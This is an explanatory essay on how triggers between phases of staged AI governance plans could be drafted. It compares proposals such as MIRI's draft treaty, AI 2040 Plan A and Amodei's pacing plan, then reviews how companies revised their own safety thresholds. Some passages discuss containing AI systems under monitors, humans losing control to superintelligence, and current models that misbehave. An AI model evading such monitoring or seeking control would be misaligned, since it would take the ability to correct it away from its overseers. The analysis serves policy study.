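# How to define the triggers between phases of a staged AI governance plan

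## What a staged plan is and what a trigger contains

A staged plan is an agreement or policy divided into phases, each with its own rules. Peace processes, commodity agreements and environmental treaties have used phases for decades, and several researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence. Under such a plan, governments immediately limit development of the most capable AI systems and specify in advance when they will tighten, loosen or end the limits. The trigger is the provision that moves the plan from one phase to the next.

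Researchers have written far more about the limits than about the triggers. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the way out of an AI agreement has received little attention, although some people see the lack of consensus about it as a barrier to signing one. Before signing, a government will want to know how long the limits would last, because they would be expensive and might reduce its military advantage.

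*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a worldwide "Halt" on the most advanced AI work until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. That phrase gives a trigger its aim, but a working trigger would also need to specify what counts as confidence, who judges it, and what happens if the judges disagree.

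### Why negotiators use phases

One reason is distrust. Two states that expect each other to cheat may still risk a small exchange, and if it goes well, each learns something about the other. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other through risky gestures if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation.

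*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) tested a related idea on people. Pairs of strangers played the same game twice for money. Each player could keep tokens or give them to the other player, which tripled their value. Both did well if both gave, but a player did better still by keeping while the other gave. The experimenters held the total stakes constant and varied the split between the two rounds. Pairs earned the most when the stakes in the second round were one and a half to two times those in the first. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), the players chose the split themselves. They gradually moved towards a similar split, and earned more with it than pairs given the same split by a computer.

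Results from volunteers in a Wisconsin laboratory may not carry over to governments. Andreoni and Samuelson also point out that a small first step is easy to fake. A state can comply with an easy first phase in order to cheat in the next one, when it has more to gain. Together with Kydd's result, this leaves the drafter a narrow range. The first phase should require sacrifices small enough that each side could survive a betrayal, but large enough that a state planning to cheat would rather not make them.

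Phases also let states learn before they commit for good. Under the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, each exporting country had a quota, which helped to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the agreement's limited duration made it possible to settle this dispute, because everyone could accept the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. The members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos also finds, in a random sample of 234 agreements, that states tend to set an end date when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out. Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares such clauses to insurance policies,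 because a state joins more readily if it can revise or leave a deal that turns out badly.

Finally, negotiators use phases to put off what they cannot yet agree on. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol set such limits two years later. Finke suggests the reverse order for AI, imposing limits on the first day and settling the conditions for lifting them later, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did.

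Postponing decisions can go badly. In the Oslo agreement of 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security and borders to talks that had to finish within five years. Mekelberg and Shapland (2018) recount in *Israeli–Palestinian Peacemaking* that the negotiators did not define the final settlement even in outline. Israel went on building settlements, the Palestinian leadership did less than it could have to restrain armed groups, and Israeli politicians who opposed the process had time to organise for the next election. The parties never reached a permanent agreement, and the temporary arrangement became indefinite.

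Delay also gives people time to prepare for the end of a limit. Finke warns that if AI developers are confident an agreement will lapse on a known date, they can spend the time before it preparing to scale up. Anyone who wants to influence the renewal decision also knows when to apply pressure.

Parties may also disagree about who goes first. The Gaza ceasefire plan calls for Hamas to disarm, Israeli troops to withdraw and rebuilding to begin. *Behind Trump's optimism* (Ben Ari, 2026) summed up the result as "No withdrawal without disarmament and no disarmament without withdrawal". *Hamas Official* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas negotiator, wanted Israel to approve the text and then begin the first phase. In November 2026, thirteen months into the ceasefire, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure to end Gaza war* (Cornwell, 2026) described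 the wider plan as effectively stalled.

### The six parts of a trigger

Suppose two rival states, Norland and Sudria, agree to limit drones that choose their own targets. Both fear that the drones will go on attacking after their operators call them off. They write this clause:

> Each state keeps at most 100 drones. The limit may rise to 300 once a recall signal stops every drone within sixty seconds. The states will test this in 500 flights at a shared range. A panel of five engineers, two from each state and one from a third country, will report whether the flights meet the condition. The two defence ministers will then decide jointly, within sixty days. If they reach no decision, the limit stays at 100. If a drone later ignores a recall signal, both states return to 100 within thirty days and seal the surplus in storage.

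The clause contains, in order, a condition, the evidence for it, a certifier, a decider, a default and a reversal.

Without the condition, the plan would say only that the limit may rise "when circumstances allow", and the ministers would have nothing to test. Norland would take "circumstances" to mean the reliability of the drones, Sudria would take it to mean calm on the border, and the two would bargain over the limit as part of whatever else they were disputing that year. The Oslo negotiators had a similar problem at the end of their process, when they had a date for a permanent settlement but no description of it.

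Without the sentence on evidence, both states accept the goal but disagree about what proves it has been met. Norland presents 20 successful flights out of 20. Even if the tests resemble real use, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 out of 500, the upper limit is 0.6%. So Sudria has good reason to ask for more flights, but because the clause sets no number, Norland can reasonably suspect that Sudria will always ask for more.

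The certifier, the body that states whether the evidence meets the condition, matters most when the results are ambiguous. Suppose three drones took seventy seconds to stop during a radio fault at the range, and Norland's engineers want to discard those flights while Sudria's want to count them. Without a panel whose fifth engineer can break the tie, each government publishes its own verdict.

If the clause doesn't say who decides whether to change the limit, the panel reports success and Norland starts building its 101st drone the next morning. Sudria protests that the panel only gives advice and that a new limit needs the consent of both governments. The text allows both readings. Some agreements might sensibly let one body both assess the results and decide whether to change the limit, but then the text has to make that plain.

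If the ministers meet and fail to agree, and there is no default, Norland can argue that the limit lapsed on the sixtieth day and Sudria that it still stands. A default settles that argument, but it also shifts bargaining power. If the limit stays at 100 whenever the ministers are deadlocked, the state that likes the limit can keep it in place by staying away from the meeting.

The reversal applies only after a success. If the limit rises and a drone ignores its recall signal in the third year, a clause with no reversal leaves Sudria to either accept 300 unreliable drones across the border or leave the agreement. A cautious government would foresee this and refuse to raise the limit, so omitting the reversal can also keep the plan from advancing.

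### Relaxing or tightening, permitting or compelling

The drone clause contains two triggers. The rise from 100 drones to 300 is a relaxing trigger because it loosens a limit, and the return to 100 is a tightening trigger. The tightening trigger is badly drafted because nobody has the job of determining whether a drone "ignored" a signal or, for example, lost its antenna. Drafters who take great care over relaxing triggers can easily neglect the tightening ones.

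Mistakes also have different consequences in the two directions. A relaxing trigger that fires too early lets a danger through, and one that fires too late wastes benefits. A tightening trigger lets the danger through when it fires too late. The direction also affects what interested parties try to do. Finke expects companies with a stake in advanced AI to work hard to satisfy a relaxation condition regardless of its purpose, and expects that other actors may spend resources on keeping the limits in place after they are no longer needed. The same companies would have strong reason to dispute the evidence for tightening.

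A second distinction is whether meeting a condition permits a change or compels it. Under the clause, the limit "may" rise, so the ministers can still refuse once the condition is met. If the word were "must", they could not refuse. In logical terms, a permitting condition is necessary for the change and a compelling one is sufficient.

Sufficient conditions are much harder to write than necessary ones, since they have to cover every danger that would have justified a refusal. Finke urges AI companies to develop the necessary conditions they already apply before releasing a model into sufficient ones that a treaty could use. After surveying candidates ranging from mathematical proofs of safety to tests against hostile users, Finke concedes that none would be enough alone.

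For a dangerous technology, there is a case for triggers that allow limits to be relaxed but require them to be tightened. If relaxation is compulsory and the condition has a loophole, the limit rises and no one has the authority to stop it. If tightening is optional, politicians must decide just when the affected companies and ministries are pressing hardest against it. But a state that mainly wants to build the technology could meet every condition and still wait indefinitely for the other side's consent, so it may refuse to sign without some promise that meeting the conditions will count towards relaxation.

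### The terms an AI plan adds

An AI plan needs the same six parts, but its concepts are less settled than a count of drones. The limits usually apply to frontier models, meaning general AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A model can therefore leave this category without changing, because more capable models have been released.

Because nobody can measure a model's danger directly, many proposals limit its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,200 years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about four months. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger because,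 as Finke notes, better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer network. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A certifier learns from an evaluation how the model performed under test. In a safety case, the developer must use results like these to argue how the model will behave in use, and the certifier must decide whether the argument holds.

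Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher expect that building it soon would by default lead to humans losing control, which is why their Halt has no fixed end date. Plans also single out AI that automates AI research, meaning systems that design, program and test new AI in place of human researchers. Such systems could shorten the time between model generations. A panel that takes sixty days to report, which is fast by treaty standards, might then deliver its finding after the developer had already replaced the model.

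### What past agreements can show

There are few precedents for a complete trigger. Finke compared eight treaty regimes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the ozone agreements, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their drafters mainly dealt with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

The cases with phases are a biased collection, because people study them for having phases. The collection leaves out agreements without phases and staged deals that were never signed. A random sample avoids this. In the sample that *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) draws from the United Nations Treaty Series, just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones have a limited duration. Figures like these show how states design agreements. They are weaker evidence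 that a design works, because states choose a design to suit the problem, and an easy problem may explain both the design and the success.

The Oslo process may also have failed for reasons other than its phasing. An assassin killed the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in 1995, and the successor elected the next year did not share Rabin's commitment to the process. Mekelberg and Shapland conclude that settling everything at once might be more productive, but Ehud Barak, a later prime minister, tried that at Camp David in 2000 and the summit also failed. The leaders had little trust in each other and no clear red lines.

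The historical cases are more useful for finding faults in a trigger's design than for predicting whether it will succeed. One case can show that a trigger can stall in a particular way, as in Gaza, where each party made its own step conditional on the other's. To show that a design makes success likely, a researcher would need to compare many similar agreements with and without it, and no such set exists for staged limits on a technology that changes as fast as AI.

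## What current AI plans say about moving between phases

Groups that want to slow AI development describe their proposed stages at length but write only briefly about how to move between them. Some would ban superintelligence until certain conditions hold, and others would let development continue at a limited speed. Several of their plans nearly define a complete trigger for an early step. For the last step, when the most dangerous systems become legal, the plans mostly rely on the judgement of an unspecified person or body.

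### Bans that end on a condition

The shortest plan is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence and not to lift the ban before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Governments could still keep the ban after both conditions are met.

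Anyone who turns that sentence into law will have to decide what counts as a consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A drafter could require that share to fall below 5% in two successive surveys. But many respondents would work for AI companies, so the drafter would also have to decide who may take part and who runs the survey. Deciding what counts as public buy-in is harder still, because American and Chinese citizens have very different ways of giving or refusing it.

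ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, set out three phases in *A Narrow Path* (October 2024). In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they build an international oversight system that can survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, with those protections in place, researchers develop the science needed for powerful AI that stays under human control. Each phase depends on reaching the goal of the one before. Moving to Phase 1 too early would do little harm, since the new institutions would only add protection. Phase 2 is riskier because it allows more powerful AI and depends on a stable oversight system. Governments may not know whether that system is stable until a state tries to break it.

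Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, have drafted the fullest legal text of any current plan, with fifteen articles and notes on precedents. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers have already passed the proposed limit, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

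Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. The conditions for ending the ban appear only in the accompanying discussion, where Scher and colleagues write that they "may include" four things. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would need a "years-long track record" of solving problems. Experts would need to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need to have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and to set up a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders might add further requirements, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

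The track record is the most testable of the four, but researchers under the ban would have to build it on models small enough to be legal. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A perfect record on weaker models would therefore provide little evidence about the systems the ban exists to prevent.

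The agreement includes a procedure for changing its limits. A Coalition Technical Body tests models trained within the limits and considers whether the thresholds need revising. It may change a threshold itself unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, vetoes the change. Amendments to the articles need consensus in the Council, and all parties meet every three years to review how the agreement is working. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the head of the technical body can also change key thresholds immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond thirty days requires the Council's approval. Since the Council acts by unanimity, either government could end an emergency tightening after thirty days by withholding approval.

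A fixed threshold weakens over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, a scale that no developer had reached before GPT-4. The agreement restricts research into such algorithms to slow this down, but someone still has to lower the threshold when research gets past the restrictions.

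The draft thus has a certifier and a decider, and the ban continues by default. But no article connects these provisions to the four conditions for lifting the ban. If China announced that its scientists had solved alignment, the technical body would have no instruction to check the claim, and the United States could refuse to lift the ban without giving a reason.

### Getting into the MIRI agreement

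Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. An appendix describes one way governments could reach the full agreement. They call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it.

In Stage One, the American and Chinese heads of state make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin tracking chips and AI research. In Stage Two, the countries open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. In Stage Three, they replace voluntary disclosure with commitments and limits that each country can verify, and the full agreement comes last.

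The stages are in a sensible order, since a state can't declare its chips before counting them, and nobody can verify a limit without a declaration to check. But the plan's only trigger for moving forward is that governments take "more substantial steps as political will increases". Political will is a cause of progress, not something negotiators can test. They could use an observable condition instead. For example, Stage Three might begin once each side has confirmed the other's declared data centres for a year, using its own satellites and intelligence.

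All of these steps tighten the rules, so if the process stalled, AI developers would remain free to continue. Scher and colleagues warn that chips would also spread more widely during a delay and become harder to track. A staged entry therefore needs a date by which each stage must start, or a rule for what the willing states do if a stage doesn't start.

### Plan A and the decision to resume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of what might happen if the American government made good choices from now on. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's material, gives the sequence.

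In the late 2020s, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both countries can audit. In the early 2030s, companies resume training more capable models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate and at the same time. In the mid-2030s, companies pause again when AI reaches the level of the best human minds, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, before superintelligence arrives, people hand the AIs final control over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy.

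The wording of the transitions becomes less precise as the stakes rise. The two governments move the chips once they are confident that they control "almost all" of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find about 98.5% of existing chips, a figure inspectors could use. The second pause begins at "around the level of top human geniuses", which evaluators could at least debate using test results. The handover happens "once we're very certain that AIs are fully aligned". Astral Codex Ten does not specify who has to be certain, or what would persuade a Chinese official who doubted the American evidence.

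The planners put the second pause at top human ability because they think their safeguards can contain a system at that level but not a superintelligence. Until researchers can trust the AIs, safety depends on keeping them in guarded data centres, where other AIs and human monitors watch them. Basing the stopping point on what the safeguards can withstand gives a drafter something firmer than a round number. The weakness is that someone has to recognise the level before a developer passes it.

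Plan A also has an informal deadline. The planners conclude that the United States and China must get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, because going too slowly carries several dangers, which Astral Codex Ten lists. The deal may collapse, as arms control between Russia and the United States did when Russia suspended New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. China might use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss to build a dangerous military AI, which the planners think would take somewhat more than a decade. Training may become so cheap that nobody can monitor it. Over a long enough period, nuclear war and engineered pandemics also become more worrying than AI.

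The AI Futures Project calls the MIRI agreement "Plan S" and treats it as the main alternative. Both plans begin by bringing chips under joint control, but they differ on when to resume training. Under Plan S, training above the threshold stays illegal for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that a five-year pause might not be enough, and that an agreement designed to last can always end early if leaders decide a shorter halt is enough. They concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement. The disagreement is largely about how long two rivals can keep a deal going, and a few arms treaties are weak evidence for any forecast of that.

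Neither plan has the United States halt AI development on its own before China agrees to a deal, although Scher and colleagues list preparations that could begin at once, such as tracking chips. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's reply to the head of Anthropic, proposes that American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible and that the government then try very hard to reach either deal. Development would resume "if, and only if" the talks fail and the Chinese leadership "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may", and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

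Allowing American developers to resume if talks with China fail is an explicit relaxation condition, which most plans lack, but both sides could easily manipulate it. American companies that want to resume would benefit from declaring that the talks had failed, and China would benefit from prolonging them while American developers remained paused. Setting a deadline for the talks and naming an official to declare failure would reduce both problems, although China would know how long to stall if it knew the deadline.

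### Pacing instead of pausing

Much of the American debate since the summer of 2026 has been about "pacing", meaning slowing AI progress without stopping it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes its main request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were asking for the means to slow down, so the letter contains no phases.

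In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is embedded evaluators, in which outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access much like an employee's. The second is democratic coordination, in which companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third is global coordination, in which democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

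Amodei writes that these steps, which look like phases, "do not need to be taken strictly in order". Step two therefore has no precondition, and finishing step one does not oblige anyone to start it. The steps differ in how many parties must agree to them: one company, then an industry, then rival governments. Evaluators inside the companies could still supply the evidence for a trigger in any later plan.

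Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and Washington called it a hoax (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

The government's main response came on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according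 to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). That would make the accord the first phase of a two-phase plan. A trigger for the second phase would state which promise must be broken, and by how many companies, before the law takes effect.

Amodei (2026) notes with approval in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline resembles the secure channels in Stage Two of MIRI's scenario.

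In the same essay, published at the end of November, Amodei also makes a more specific proposal than the September one. He outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits tied to capability. The government could block both the release of a model and its use inside the company.

The speed limit comes closest to a trigger of any of the pacing proposals. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. When the wait is over, the restriction ends unless the agency acts, even if nobody has found the model safe. This makes the rule easy to apply and hard to stall, but if the agency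 were slow or timid, the restriction would end on schedule for every model unless another part of the law prevented it.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would slow AI development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, using the same group's modelling, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with high uncertainty. The two estimates share a model, so their agreement adds little confidence. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

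His fifth element, as Parekh summarises it, would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Several companies already apply similar safety frameworks to themselves. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, separates three abilities that a society needs: to make new capabilities safe, to assess how risky they are, and to hold development back when necessary. With a threshold of this kind, the ability to hold development back depends on the ability to assess risk.

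Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that the second is not ready. In Westover's view, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would end up approving dangerous models. Westover adds that the method might slow development too late, and that a promise to stop later persuades a rival less than making the sacrifice of stopping now, much as Kydd's work on risky gestures would predict. Westover would limit AI research now, using simple rules such as a six-month wait, and seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. The ban would still need a condition for ending it, and Westover's is no more exact than MIRI's.

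Anthropic has begun to apply parts of Amodei's plan to itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The second measure has a date, a condition and a default of waiting. But Anthropic has not defined satisfactory progress, and it judges that progress itself while losing money by waiting.

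Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum, leaving the states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, despite considering Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Under a staged plan, a state such as California could then tighten its own rules while a federal trigger was delayed.

### The case against any staged slowdown

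The commonest objection is that a rival would keep going. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. (As a tightening trigger, that promise has a condition and no other part.)

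Scher and colleagues accept much of the premise. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that under a deal between the two countries somebody else would catch up after perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover the whole world, with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against those who refuse. Lifland and colleagues reply that a purely American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods.

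This dispute depends on how long the safety work would take. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the danger, the American lead might last for a useful part of that time. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland expects the work to take many years. If Lifland is right, no American plan can last long enough alone, and the government would need a treaty with China well before it had to decide when to relax any restrictions.

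A second objection is that developers would have nothing useful to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks it is no longer true, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. The objection still applies to a long halt at a fixed level, because researchers may eventually learn all they can from the permitted models. It would then be reasonable to ask whether a slightly higher limit would teach them more. Plan A allows for a higher limit by raising its ceiling over time, while the MIRI agreement leaves the decision to the Council.

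Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting progress and resuming "in a worse position later on" looks like a blunder. Algorithmic progress supports this worry. If methods kept improving threefold each year during a five-year halt on training, the first legal run afterwards would be as effective as a run using 243 times as much computation before the halt. Limiting research would reduce that jump, as would raising the ceiling on training in small steps. Ending the halt abruptly, on a fixed date or after a sudden withdrawal, would bring the whole jump at once. Leicht favours choosing a pace, but complains that nobody has defined what that means, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready.

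Critics also point to the benefits people would lose, since technology has usually made life better. Astral Codex Ten concedes that holding technology back has historically been one of the worst possible bets. One reply is that a controlled path could still bring very fast growth and medical progress, so the choice is between a fast future and a faster, more dangerous one. That reply depends on speculative forecasts, including economic growth above 100% a year. Scher and colleagues argue more modestly that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, for example in medicine.

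Enforcement might also be dangerous, because governments that track chips, monitor training runs and watch researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that without an agreement, the first company to build an obedient superintelligence would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people. They also argue against relying on defences and adaptation, because attackers with new AI may have an advantage until defenders catch up, and some threats, such as biological weapons, may never favour the defender. Both arguments assume that superintelligence is fairly close and would be very powerful. A reader who doubts that will find the limits harder to justify and will want a trigger that can loosen them if the danger fails to appear, which none of the plans contains.

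### The plans compared

The table lists the six parts of a trigger for each main transition. "Open" marks a part that the plan does not specify. The rows on Plan A follow Astral Codex Ten's account.

| Plan and transition | Condition | Evidence | Certifier | Decider | Default | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*: lifting the ban | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Open | Open | Open | Ban continues | Open |
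| *A Narrow Path*: entering Phase 2 | Superintelligence prevented; stable international system | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Scher and colleagues: lifting the ban | Four suggestions that conditions "may include" | Track record lasting years | Open | Executive Council, by consensus | Ban continues | Open |
| Scher and colleagues: moving up a stage | More political will | Open | Open | United States and China | Open | Open |
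| Plan A: resuming training | Almost all chips under joint control | Chip records and audits | Auditors from both countries | United States and China | Open | Open |
| Plan A: handing over final control | "Very certain" that AIs are aligned | Alignment research | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Lifland: resuming after an American pause | Talks fail and China seems set on racing | Open | Open | Open | Pause continues | Open |
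| Amodei: ending the waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | None needed | None needed | Agency may extend | Wait ends | Open |
| Anthropic: starting its next model | Satisfied with safety and security progress | Open | Anthropic | Anthropic | Delay continues | Open |

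## What happened when AI companies reached their own triggers

The leading AI companies have applied triggers to themselves since 2023, and no other AI triggers have a track record. Each company publishes a safety framework that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. When a model came near one of the stated capability levels, the company usually added safeguards before it was sure the model had reached that level. Companies also revised the levels and the safeguards, once within days of needing them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause.

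### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a tightening trigger that a company writes for itself. If a model reaches a specified capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have specified safeguards in place. Until they are ready, it must hold back the release or, under stricter versions, stop training.

Supporters hoped that conditional pauses would unite people who disagreed about the danger, since someone who expects no catastrophe can still accept a pause that begins only if a dangerous capability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued that conditional pausing could win much broader support than an immediate pause and so make regulation easier to pass. He and his critics were still debating this in 2026, in the comments on his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

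Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

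*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They all resume only after someone has analysed the capability, put precautions in place and shown that the work meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or the law. They warn that the scheme could violate antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The companies wrote separate policies instead, so nobody has tested this trigger.

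### The third safety level

Anthropic first reworded a trigger in October 2024. Its 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought such a model would need ASL-3 protection.

The same revision required Anthropic to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of having the model pass tests chosen in advance. This put the burden of proof on the company, but also removed the fixed tests that an outsider could have checked. Anthropic admitted several lapses under the old rules, including finishing one round of tests three days late and, in one domain, not designing the tests to provide the required safety margin. It extended the interval between tests from three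 months to six, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict it reliably.

Anthropic kept its models under ASL-2 safeguards until May 2025, when it first activated ASL-3. It changed the policy twice in the weeks before. On 31 March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not come neatly grouped into levels. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The standard already did not cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. After the change, it did not cover theft by any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state.

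Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not determined that it had. The trigger therefore fired early, as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, which weakened the case that they were safe without proving they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

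Anthropic had a reasonable argument for narrowing the security standard. The ASL-3 threat was that many ordinary users might get help with a weapon, and such users would be more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it. But because of the timing, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or avoiding a delay to the release.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

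OpenAI's first "High" designation in biology followed a similar course. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability. A model has High capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. In July 2025, OpenAI gave this designation to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition, and called the decision precautionary.

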